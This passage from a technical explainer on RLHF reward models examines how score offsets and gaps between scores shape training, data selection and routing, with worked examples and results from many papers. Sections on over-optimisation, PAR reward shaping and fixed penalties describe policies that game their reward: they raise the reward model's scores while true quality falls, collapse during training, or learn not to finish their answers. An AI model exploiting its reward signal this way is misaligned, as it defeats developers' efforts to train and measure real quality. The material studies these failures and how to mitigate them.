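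Another common change is to discard groups in which every answer gets the same reward. DAPO, a variant that *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses, keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. This selection affects the baseline. If a policy solves a problem 5 percent of the time, only about a third of its groups of eight answers will contain a correct one, and the average success rate in those groups is about 15 percent. The baseline for the remaining groups is therefore about 0.15 instead of 0.05, and a correct answer gets an advantage of about 0.85 instead of 0.95. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses this kind of bias and proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales the bias but does not remove it.

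### When an offset attaches itself to a format

So far, we have assumed that the offset is the same for every response to a prompt. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a reward model may not learn it that way. The network takes the prompt and response as input in one text. If every training response to a request for an academic paper is written as an academic paper, the network can attach the offset to the format as easily as to the request. The training loss is the same either way, because both responses in each pair share the format.

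The arbitrary level of the scores can affect training when the policy writes in a format that the prompt didn't ask for. Suppose the reward model tends to score technical articles higher than advertisements, regardless of quality. If a user asks for an advertisement and the policy writes a technical article, the article may outscore a good advertisement because of its format. Subtracting a group baseline doesn't remove this advantage, because the whole group doesn't share it.

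Wang and colleagues give the example of a request for a healthy-eating advertisement. An ordinary reward model scored a technical article (−3.01) higher than an actual advertisement (−3.15). Their corrected reward model scored the advertisement (−4.19) higher than the article (−5.76).

The correction, called prompt bias calibration, adds a second output to the reward model that uses the prompt to predict C, the average score of the responses to it. An extra term in the loss penalises the squared distance between C and each of the two scores in a pair. Developers subtract C from the scores during reinforcement learning.

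Since C depends only on the prompt, subtracting it can't change how the reward model ranks responses to that prompt. Any improvement in the ranking must come from the extra term in the loss. When C lies halfway between two scores, their squared distances from C add up to half the square of the gap between them, so this term also penalizes large gaps.

The evidence that the correction produces better policies is mixed. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b, a language model released in 2023, with PPO and different reward models:

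| Test | Ordinary reward model | With prompt bias calibration |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 43.82 | 43.84 |
| DROP (reading and reasoning) | 29.53 | 31.61 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 31.65 | 30.99 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 36.57 | 38.50 |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 3.09 | 2.98 |

None of these tests directly measures whether a policy writes in the requested format. A version that also corrects for response length scored 3.67 on MT-Bench, but that gain can't be credited to the prompt correction alone. The correction also lowered the score on the ordinary chat questions of a reward model benchmark from 89.7 to 74.0, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their added constraints reduce the reward model's accuracy.

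### When the policy controls how many rewards it gets

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best if every policy receives the constant equally often. It can change the best policy when rewards come at each step and the number of steps depends on the policy.

Suppose an agent in a maze loses 1 point per step and gets 10 points for reaching the exit. One route takes three steps and another takes eight. Adding 2 to the reward for each step reverses their order:

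| Route | Total at −1 per step | Total at +1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps | 7 | 13 |
| Eight steps | 2 | 18 |

With the second set of rewards, the agent gets an even higher total by never leaving the maze. Comparisons between segments of equal length can't distinguish the two sets of rewards, because the added constant raises or lowers both segments' totals by the same amount.

In the usual model, people's preferences between two segments depend on the sum of the rewards in each. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows that even unlimited preferences of this kind may fail to identify a reward function whose optimal policies are correct when routes from the same state can differ in length. Skalse and colleagues used an empty fragment to fix the level, but the datasets that Knox and colleagues describe pair only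 segments of equal length.

They propose that people instead judge segments by regret, meaning how far the agent's choices fall short of the best possible ones. Walking towards the exit has no regret if the agent loses 1 point per step, but it does if the agent earns 1 point per step, because reaching the exit ends the rewards. The two cases then produce different preferences, which reveals the level of the rewards. This only works if people can recognise good decisions, which is harder in domains they know less about.

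Language models usually get one score for a complete response, so the number of tokens doesn't change how many times the policy receives the offset. But if a reward model scores every step of a solution and training adds up the scores, the choice of zero determines whether an extra step raises or lowers the total. If every step scores +0.5, a six-step solution gets 3 points and a three-step solution gets 1.5. If every step scores −0.5, the totals are −3 and −1.5, so the shorter solution scores higher. *DeepSeekMath* tested this kind of training and subtracted the group's average step score before adding up the scores, so a step raises the total if it scores above that average and lowers it if it scores below.

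### A fixed penalty for unfinished responses

The level also matters when developers replace some of the reward model's scores with a fixed number. Suppose they give −1 to any response that reaches the length limit before finishing. Whether this is a mild penalty depends on the prompt offset, which changes the scores of finished responses but not the −1.

Take a reference policy that is equally likely to write the better poem, the worse poem or an unfinished one, and set β to 1. The formula for the best policy gives:

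| Prompt offset | Scores of the finished poems | Score of the unfinished poem | How often the best policy leaves the poem unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 11 and 9 | −1 | 0.0005% |
| 0 | 1 and −1 | −1 | 10.7% |
| −10 | −9 and −11 | −1 | 99.96% |

The three versions of the reward model fit the preference pairs equally well. With the third, the penalty for an unfinished poem is the highest score available, so the policy learns not to finish its poems.

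Subtracting the group mean afterwards doesn't help. Scores of −9, −11 and −1 have a mean of −7, so the advantages are −2, −4 and +6, and the unfinished poem still has the highest. Developers can avoid the problem by scoring the unfinished poem with the reward model and subtracting the penalty from that score. The offset then applies to all three poems and cancels when the mean is subtracted.

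## Does the size of the gaps affect the trained model?

The size of the gaps between scores affects most reinforcement learning, even though comparisons determine the gaps less reliably than the order of responses. Best-of-n depends only on the order. Sun and colleagues argue that only the order matters for optimization in general, which is true of best-of-n but not of most reinforcement learning. They say a reward model only has to match the true reward up to an order-preserving transformation, which may change the predicted preference rates but "won't affect optimization results". They point out that people use neural classifiers for their accuracy even though these classifiers are often overconfident, and that getting the probabilities right as well may be a harder problem.

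### Where the order is enough

Best-of-n keeps the same answer whether two answers score 7 and 5 or 700 and 5. Suppose that a response outscores a share u of everything the policy might write to the prompt. It wins if the other n − 1 responses all score lower, which happens with probability u^(n−1), and it has n chances to be in the draw. Best-of-n therefore multiplies its probability by

n × u^(n−1)

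*InfAlign* gives this formula for the case without ties. With n = 4, a response that beats 90 percent of the others becomes 2.9 times as probable, and one that beats half of them becomes half as probable. The formula depends on the response's rank but not its score. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-n.

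The order of the scores is also enough to determine the result of an unconstrained search. The best policy then produces only the highest-scoring response to each prompt, whether that response leads by 2 points or by 0.01. Sun and colleagues name sampling-based optimisation and contextual bandits (problems in which a learner picks one option in each situation) as such settings, and their own experiments used best-of-n.

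### Gaps and the KL penalty

A KL penalty makes the size of the gaps matter. Under the best policy, the odds of writing response 1 rather than response 2 are the odds under the reference policy multiplied by e^(gap/β). If the reference policy writes both equally often, the best policy writes the higher-scored one this often:

| Gap | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 55% | 73% |
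| 1 | 73% | 88% | 99.995% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 4 | 98% | 99.97% | almost 100% |

With β at 1, a gap of 2 splits the probability 88 to 12, while a gap of 0.1 with the same ranking splits it 52 to 48. The split depends only on the ratio of the gap to β, so a developer who switches to a reward model that doubles every gap has to double β to get the same policy.

Without a KL penalty, multiplying every score by the same number makes little difference to the trained model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that the common factor cancels because Adam, the usual training algorithm, divides its updates by the recent size of the gradients. With a penalty, the factor changes how much weight the score has relative to the penalty.

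No choice of β can undo a transformation that changes gaps unevenly. Suppose the reference policy writes three poems equally often and β is 1. If the poems score 0, 1 and 2, the best policy writes them 9, 24 and 67 percent of the time. If they score 0, 1.9 and 2, the shares are 7, 44 and 49 percent. The ranking is the same, but with the second set of scores the policy writes the second-ranked poem almost as often as the top one.

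*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that if a reward ranks responses correctly, the best policy for that reward improves on the reference policy as measured by the true reward. But the improvement can be tiny. Suppose two poems have true scores of 1 and −1, and the reference policy writes each half the time, for an average of 0. With β at 1, training on the true gap of 2 raises the average to 0.76, while training on a gap of 0.1 raises it to 0.05.

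### One policy for many prompts

The size of the gaps also matters when a policy can't produce the best response to every prompt. The same weights produce all its responses, so a change that improves its arithmetic may make its poetry worse.

The two answers to a sum scored 7 and 5, and the two poems scored 1 and −1. If a policy can give the better response to only one of the two prompts, its total score is 7 − 1 = 6 with the better answer and the worse poem, or 5 + 1 = 6 with the worse answer and the better poem, so the total is the same either way.

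Raising the 7 to 17 leaves all four scores in the same order, but the first policy now wins 16 to 6. Raising the 1 to 4 instead makes the second policy win 9 to 6. Sun and colleagues require the correct order both within and across prompts. That is more than ordinary preference pairs determine, but it still doesn't determine which policy is better. Whitfill and Slocum's proof about developers with identical labels and different priorities depends on the same kind of trade-off.

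### Small gaps slow training down

In reinforcement learning, the policy changes in many small steps, and the size of the gaps affects how fast it improves. With a gap of 2, the policy that wrote two poems equally often got an average push of 0.5 towards the better one. With a gap of 0.1, the push would be 0.025, or 20 times weaker.

Razin and colleagues measure the size of the gaps with the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores of the policy's responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two independently sampled responses. In the two-poem example, it is 1 for a gap of 2 and 0.0025 for a gap of 0.1. Multiplying all scores by c multiplies the reward variance by c², so comparing the reward variances of different reward models makes sense only if their scores are on the same scale.

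Their main theorem gives a minimum training time. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the average covers the training prompts and the policy as it was at the start. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. This applies to the true reward as well as the reward model's scores. When the variance is low, the objective is nearly flat around the starting policy. Razin and colleagues show that it also can't steepen quickly as the policy moves.

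A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly but give nearly the same score to every response that the policy is likely to write, and training will then be extremely slow. High accuracy doesn't prevent this, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores.

Razin and colleagues also prove that a reward model can train a policy quickly even if it ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly. For example, a reward model might score one excellent response far above 999 others and rank those 999 in exactly the wrong order. It gets only 999 of the 499,500 pairs right, or 0.2 percent. If the policy already writes the excellent response now and then, training soon makes it common. The proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response, and training that follows the exact gradient instead of estimating it from samples.

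### An accurate reward model that taught slowly

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five new reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM. The pairs came from the policy's own responses, from a public dataset called UltraFeedback, or from a mixture of both. They made another reward model by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. They then put all the scores on a common scale and measured the following (two of the five mixtures are left out here):

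| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| No pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained with leave-one-out baselines. Training on the squeezed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did.

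After one training pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, including one that the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy does harm. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell. Policies trained with accurate reward models also usually moved less from the starting policy to reach a given true reward.

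A second experiment used four public reward models with several starting policies, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. The reward model with the highest variance was the least accurate of the four on RewardBench. It produced the largest rise in its own scores, but without a matching rise in the true reward. Large gaps speed up training towards whatever responses the reward model scores highly, even if those responses are bad.

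### Why large scores deserve less trust

Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality of a response plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve. A response with an exceptionally high score probably owes part of it to a lucky error. Gao and colleagues give the formula for this case:

expected quality above average = (score above average) × V / (V + E)

If true quality and the error in the score have equal variance, a response that scores 4 points above average has an expected true quality only 2 points above average, and one that scores 10 points above average has an expected true quality 5 points above. The shortfall grows with the score.

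In this simple case, a higher score still means a better response on average, so optimising a policy for the score does no harm. Real training can go worse. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward and trained smaller ones, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons it had labelled. They then optimised a policy against the smaller models with best-of-n or PPO. The true score rose at first and later fell while the smaller model's score kept rising, a pattern called over-optimisation.

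With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the true score:

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)
reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model, among other things. On the first curve, if a is 1 and b is 0.2, the true score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to its starting level when d is 5. Gao and colleagues chose this curve after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better true scores.

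They also found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. With the penalty, the true score stopped rising sooner and was no higher at the same distance from the starting policy. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

After that 2022 work, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derived a law that also accounts for how much preference data the reward model had. The tests used a true reward model with 70 billion parameters and imitations with 0.6 to 4 billion. The law explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results and held across model sizes, noise levels and ways of optimising the policy.

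### A penalty that pulls the scores towards zero

The Bradley-Terry loss encourages extreme scores because it keeps falling as the gap in a correctly ranked pair widens. Training can easily widen a gap by enlarging the internal numbers that the reward model's last layer turns into a score. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measures the overall size of these numbers for each text. It identifies excessive variation in this size across texts as the main reason reward models overfit their training data and do worse on unfamiliar texts.

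Their remedy is batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss when the scores in a training batch don't sum to zero. They tested it on familiar and new prompts, with responses from familiar and new language models, and it made the reward models more robust in all four combinations. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, it improved accuracy on the complex tasks in RM-Bench, a reward model benchmark, by more than 5 percent. A policy trained with the resulting reward model wrote responses 40 percent shorter on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat responses, and its win rate rose by 7 percent.

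Scores of 50 and −50 also sum to zero, so the penalty doesn't directly limit the gap within a pair. It penalizes extreme scores that other scores in the batch don't offset. The experiments suggest that this helps, but a gap of 2 from such a reward model still needs checking against annotators' choices.

### Putting a ceiling on the reward

Developers can also leave the reward model alone and change its scores before reinforcement learning. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a reward with a ceiling that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses

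reward = σ(score − score of a reference response)

PAR's reward is the Bradley-Terry probability that an annotator would prefer the policy's response to a reference response from the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. If there are several reference responses, PAR averages the probabilities. A response that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5. Raising its score by 2 points adds 0.38, the next 2 points add 0.10, and the 6 points after that add 0.02. The reward therefore increases little in the range where high scores are least reliable.

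Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, with PPO on about 33,000 examples. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the results with the model before reinforcement learning. The win rates below, from AlpacaEval 2.0, include a correction for length, and MT-Bench is a conversation test:

| Reward used in training | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 |
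| Unchanged score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Score rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Clipping failed even though it limits the reward at any given moment. One possible reason is that the limits rise with the running mean, so the policy can keep increasing its reward by raising all its scores, whereas PAR's reference responses are fixed.

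These results exaggerate the benefit for a careful developer. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.005), and the table compares models after one full pass through the data, when the policy trained on unchanged scores had already collapsed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best win rate reached at any point in training. Its main advantage is keeping the win rate high for longer, so the developer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

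The effect also depends on the model and the algorithm. On another dataset, PPO with unchanged scores eventually failed for three of four language models, including Gemma2-9B, whose win rate fell to zero. The fourth, Qwen3-4B-Base, improved gradually with or without PAR. PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no value model. This fits Fu and colleagues' explanation that very large rewards make it hard for the value model to learn to predict accurately.

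### Rewards made from ranks

A developer who distrusts the gaps can discard them. *InfAlign* samples responses from the reference policy, 100 per prompt in its experiments, and replaces each score with the share of these responses that score lower, counting ties as half. Any order-preserving transformation of the scores leaves this share unchanged, and the share cannot exceed 1, however extreme the original score.

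This also gives β a fixed meaning. Without ties, the scores of the reference policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt. With β at 0.1, the best policy's responses then score higher than the reference policy's 90 percent of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 1.30, whatever the prompt or the reward model. Even spacing also simplifies Z, the sum over every possible response in the formula for the best policy, to β(e^(1/β) − 1). *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) builds on this kind of reward and needed 20 reference responses per prompt in one experiment.

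Even spacing is also a choice of gaps, and it isn't always the best one. *InfAlign* found that if users will see the best of four responses, training should use e^(10u) as the reward, where u is the share of reference responses that a response beats. This makes differences near the top count much more than differences in the middle. Compared with the best competing method, it raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3 percent for helpfulness and 8 percent for summaries. To defend against attackers who keep trying until they get a harmful response, *InfAlign* instead used a function that gives more weight to differences at the bottom.

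Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, apply ranks inside GRPO. Their method gives the best response in a group an advantage of +2 and the worst −2, and spaces the rest evenly between them. With four responses, three of them nearly equal, the two methods give:

| Score | GRPO advantage | GOPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | +0.61 | +2.00 |
| 4.9 | +0.58 | +0.67 |
| 4.8 | +0.55 | −0.67 |
| −3.0 | −1.73 | −2.00 |

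GRPO mainly trains the policy to avoid the bad response. GOPO also makes the response that scored 4.8 less likely, although the reward model predicts that 45 percent of annotators would prefer it to the top-scoring one. Choi and colleagues argue that the order of scores is more reliable than their size. They intend small differences to count for more, but GOPO also amplifies any that are only noise.

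The experiments compared GOPO with GRPO on language models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using groups of eight responses and tasks such as summarising posts. GOPO reached higher reward model scores throughout, and another language model chose its responses more often than GRPO's at most stages of training. In three of these experiments, GOPO matched GRPO's final validation score early, and its responses at that point won 52 percent of comparisons with GRPO's final responses.

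Part of this speed may come from the size of GOPO's advantages rather than from its use of ranks. In a group of eight, GOPO's advantages have an average square of 1.71, compared with 1 for GRPO, so they are about 31 percent larger. Larger advantages push the policy harder against the KL penalty, and Choi and colleagues report that the policy moves away from its starting point faster under GOPO. A comparison with advantages of equal size would show how much the ranks contribute.

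*RRC* (2026) argues instead that training needs well-calibrated gaps as well as the correct order. The gaps should be proportional to the true differences in quality, it argues, because they determine how strongly training pushes each response relative to the others. It constructs the gaps by comparing each response with a set of responses from the reference policy. The gap between two responses is large if one beats many of these reference responses and the other beats few.

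Such a gap still depends on which responses the reference policy writes. Suppose 2 percent of its answers to a medical question are dangerous and the reward model ranks them last. With evenly spaced ranks, an answer just good enough to beat all of them gets a reward of 0.02, so the policy gains no more by replacing a dangerous answer with that one than by moving a safe answer from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. Bradley-Terry gaps might not reflect the danger correctly either, but they can be larger for some differences than for others. Evenly spaced ranks give every prompt the same spread of rewards, even when all the responses are equally good.

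## Can scores be compared across prompts?

GRPO and rank-based rewards compare each response only with other responses to the same prompt. But developers also use scores in ways that seem to need a common scale for all prompts:

- They remove every response below a fixed score from a dataset.
- They keep the highest-scored share of a pool that covers many prompts, which is called pooled selection.
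- They rank language models by average score.
- They send each prompt to the language model that they expect to score highest on it, which is called routing.

The developer with four scored responses and room for only two faces the second case. Adding an offset to both poems' scores changes which responses survive:

| Offset added to prompt B | Scores of the poems | Two highest of the four | Responses that score above 4.5 |
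|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and −1 | Both answers to the sum | Both answers to the sum |
| 5 | 6 and 4 | The better answer and the better poem | Both answers and the better poem |
| 10 | 11 and 9 | Both poems | All four |

The training loss is the same in every row, so nothing in the preference pairs favours keeping the answers over keeping the poems.

In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) conclude that, in general, a language model's expected score on a prompt depends on an arbitrary value and "need not be learnable even in principle". Scores are therefore not guaranteed to share a common level across prompts. A trained reward model's scores may still share one, but only experiments can show whether they do.

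### One winner per prompt, or the best of the pool

The choice between the two kinds of selection arose as early as *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), which trained a language model by repeating three steps: generate responses, keep those with high scores, and train the model to imitate them. The main version keeps only the highest-scoring of K responses to each prompt, so prompt offsets don't affect the selection.

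They also describe a global version, in which the model writes one response to each prompt and the highest-scoring 1/K of the whole batch is kept. They say this uses samples more efficiently, but they mainly used the per-prompt version because they considered comparisons across prompts meaningless for a reward model trained to compare responses to the same prompt.

One of their experiments added noise to the scores. For a random fifth of prompts, the noise included a shift of between −0.75 and 1 point, shared by all responses to the same prompt. RAFT with 32 responses per prompt still performed well. PPO, which sampled one response per prompt, learned much more slowly and reached a lower true reward. The PPO result reflects both the random noise and the shift, so it doesn't measure the effect of the shift alone.

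### A direct test of pooled selection

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how bad global ranking would be, which Dong and colleagues did not. They kept a fixed share of a pool of responses by score, then checked the kept responses against independent ratings. Their main pool came from HelpSteer, a public dataset, and had 378 prompts with four responses each. One annotator had rated the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 4. For each reward model, they kept the top-scoring 30 percent, or 454 responses.

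A random selection would have an average rating of 2.83, and sorting by the ratings themselves would give 3.73. The six reward models reached 3.20 to 3.33, which is 41 to 56 percent of the possible improvement.

Some of that improvement could come from ranking responses correctly within each prompt, so the researchers used reference centring to isolate the contribution of the level. Two small language models wrote twelve extra responses to each prompt, and the researchers subtracted the average score of these twelve from each candidate's score. If reference responses scored 6 on average for prompt A and 0 for prompt B, the developer's four scores would become 1, −1, 1 and −1. The subtraction removes any prompt offset and keeps the ranking within each prompt the same.

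If the level of the scores were only noise, centring should have improved the selection. It made the selection worse for all six reward models:

| Reward model | Training labels | Average rating, raw scores | Average rating, centred scores | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | Pairs | 3.27 | 2.94 | −0.33 |
| Skywork (Llama-3.1-8B) | Pairs | 3.24 | 2.98 | −0.26 |
| Tulu-3-8B | Pairs | 3.20 | 3.06 | −0.15 |
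| URM-8B | Ratings | 3.28 | 3.13 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | 3.33 | 3.20 | −0.13 |
| DPA-7B | Ratings | 3.31 | 3.25 | −0.07 |

The first three rows matter most for the theoretical argument. Developers trained URM, ArmoRM and DPA on ratings of single responses, including HelpSteer ratings for ArmoRM and DPA, and such ratings constrain the level. The other three learned from preference pairs, which leave the level free. Yet selecting by their raw scores worked nearly as well, and two of them lost the most from centring, so the level they had acquired was useful.

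Centring replaced between 23 and 50 percent of the selected responses. The highest figure was for Skywork-V2, where the added responses had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for the removed ones. Centring treats a prompt whose responses are all good the same as one whose responses are all poor, so it removed responses from the prompts with the best candidates and added responses from those with the worst.

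The size of the loss is an inexact measure of how useful the level is, because a mean of twelve reference scores is noisy and depends on which model wrote the responses. Using only the six responses written by one of the two small models reduced the average rating by a further 0.03 to 0.09. The researchers also tried subtracting only a fraction of the reference mean, in steps of a tenth. They chose the best fraction on one half of the prompts and applied it to the other half. The best fraction was zero for every reward model on both halves, except on one half for Tulu-3.

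Centring also made selection worse for other kinds of text and other measures of quality. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a response follows its instructions, centring lowered the share of selected responses that passed by 6 to 11 percentage points. On summaries of news articles, the selected summaries covered less of the key content after centring for five of the six reward models, though the effect was clear for only four. Two language models used as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also selected worse HelpSteer responses after centring.

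### How an unsupervised level can be informative

A reward model computes all its scores with the same weights, so what it learns from score differences between answers to some prompts also affects the average score on others. Suppose it learns from many preference pairs to subtract 3 points for a factual error. If all three answers about the capital of Australia contain an error and all three about the capital of France do not, the answers about France will score 3 points higher on average. The correct answers get the higher average even though no annotator compared answers about Australia with answers about France.

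Comparing scores across prompts works only for properties that differ between responses to the same prompt, for at least some prompts in the training data. The training data doesn't constrain any amount the network adds to a score because of the prompt itself, such as when it asks for a poem.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest two related explanations, which they describe as speculation. Training sets usually contain many prompts with few responses each, which may lead the network to learn a single scale because that helps it generalise. Some responses, such as refusals to answer, may also lose to the alternatives on almost any prompt, which gives different prompts a common low point.

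In an experiment by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski on HelpSteer, a prompt's average score had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.58 with its average human rating. When they replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction and scored the same responses again, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. This suggests that the useful part of the level comes from how well the responses answer the prompt, since a general impression of good writing would have survived the change.

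### Training on the right prompt means

The centring experiment removes the level from finished reward models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained new ones that differed only in what they learned about the level. They used squared error on the ratings of four responses per prompt, which splits into two parts:

average squared error = (error in the differences between responses) + (mean score − mean rating)²

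Suppose two answers have ratings of 4 and 2, and the reward model scores them 7 and 5. The scores differ by 2, as the ratings do, so the first part is zero. The mean score is 6 and the mean rating is 3, so the second part is 3², or 9.

One version of the training used both parts. Another shuffled the mean ratings among prompts, so that the network learned a wrong level. A third left out the second part altogether, which leaves the level as free as it is with preference pairs. The researchers trained each version five times on 5,239 prompts, at two network sizes, and tested the results on 1,123 new prompts:

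| Network size | Prompt means in training | Average rating of the top 30 percent | Pairs ranked correctly within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Correct | 3.35 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion | Shuffled | 3.23 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion | None | 3.23 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion | Correct | 3.30 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion | Shuffled | 3.18 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion | None | 3.20 | 74.2% |

Random selection would give 2.85. Training with the correct means improved the selection by about 0.1 points in every matched comparison, even though the networks trained without means ranked slightly more pairs correctly. A developer who chose among these reward models by pairwise accuracy, the usual benchmark measure, would therefore pick a worse one for filtering a dataset.

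The networks trained without means still made selections 0.35 to 0.38 points above random, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for the networks with correct means. Supervising the level helped, but most of the benefit of selecting by score was available without it.

Results were less favourable for networks trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on a different dataset, HelpSteer2. From the original pool of 378 prompts, the 1.7-billion-parameter version selected responses with an average rating of 3.04, compared with 3.22 for a version trained on ratings with the correct means. Developers therefore can't count on every small reward model to learn as useful a level as the large public ones did.

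### What a predictable level proves

If the level of the scores were random from prompt to prompt, nobody could predict it for a new prompt. Hasanaliyev and colleagues tested this with 4,000 prompts, split equally among coding, mathematics, instruction following and general chat. Five language models each wrote 32 responses to every prompt, and three reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss scored them. For each combination of language model and reward model, the researchers fitted a linear formula to predict the average of the 32 scores from an embedding of the prompt alone.

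They measured success on new prompts by R², the share of the variation that the formula explains. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a formula that does no better than guessing the overall mean, and negative for one that does worse. The ranges below cover the five language models:

| Reward model | All prompts | Coding only | Mathematics only | Instruction following only | General chat only |
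|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 0.46 to 0.59 | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.19 to 0.34 | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.39 to 0.49 |
| GRM-2B | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.51 to 0.61 | −0.21 to 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
| InternLM | 0.22 to 0.44 | 0.17 to 0.36 | 0.02 to 0.12 | −0.14 to 0.06 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

The level clearly follows a pattern, though the pattern is weak within some categories. But a predictable level may be wrong. If a reward model scored every poem 10 points too high, the formula would still predict those scores very well, because the embedding shows which prompts ask for poems.

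HelpSteer2 shows that this concern is realistic. Its human ratings are not detectably more alike for two responses to the same prompt than for responses to different prompts. Even so, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski predicted 7 to 31 percent of the variation in prompts' average scores from an embedding of the prompt.

### Choosing a model for each prompt

Hasanaliyev and colleagues used their predictions for routing. For each prompt, the router chooses the language model with the highest value of

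predicted average score − λ × cost of the model

where λ sets how much a unit of cost counts against a point of score. The language models all answer the same prompt, so they share its offset and the offset can't change which one wins.

Errors in predicting the offset cancel too. The researchers fitted a separate ridge regression for each language model, and ridge regression's predictions are linear in the scores it is fitted to. If two regressions use the same prompts, the offset contributes the same amount to both predictions, however badly the embedding captures it, so comparing them leaves only the difference between the language models. Successful routing is therefore no evidence that scores are comparable across prompts.

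For all three reward models, the router gave better combinations of score and cost than using one language model for everything or choosing at random. It also did about as well as a baseline that was given each prompt's category and always used the best language model for that category. The same method worked on multiple-choice questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the main experiments, however, the reward models were also used to evaluate the results, so these show that the router found responses with high scores, which people may or may not prefer.

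With the cost term, the router again depends on a comparison between prompts, this time of the gaps between models' scores. Suppose a large language model would raise the expected score by 2 points on the sum and by 0.5 on the poem, and using it costs the equivalent of 1 point. The router then uses the large model only for the sum. But if annotators' choices are noisier for poems, the two improvements in quality could be equal.

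### Scores cluster by prompt more than ratings do

The level contains useful information, but it also varies more than it should. One way to measure the variation is by the share of the variance in scores that lies between prompts. The developer's four scores have a total variance of 10, and the prompt means, 6 and 0, account for 9 of it, or 90 percent. Adding 6 to the poems' scores would reduce this share to zero.

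Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated this share for scores and for human ratings of the same responses. On HelpSteer, it was 45 to 65 percent for eighteen reward models and judges, and 26 percent for the human ratings. Part of this difference may come from noise in the ratings, since only one person rated each response. Correcting for this noise raises the share for human ratings to somewhere between 32 and 55 percent, depending on how reliable one assumes the raters are.

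Noise can't explain the results on HelpSteer2. The human share there was about zero, while the six main reward models had shares of 34 to 64 percent. Response length doesn't explain much of the clustering either, because adjusting for it lowered the shares by at most 5 percentage points.

A large share is useful as a warning that the choice of prompts will strongly influence any pooled selection, but it doesn't by itself make the selection bad. Applying the same order-preserving transformation to all the scores can change the share without changing which responses are selected.

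### Moving a threshold to a new dataset

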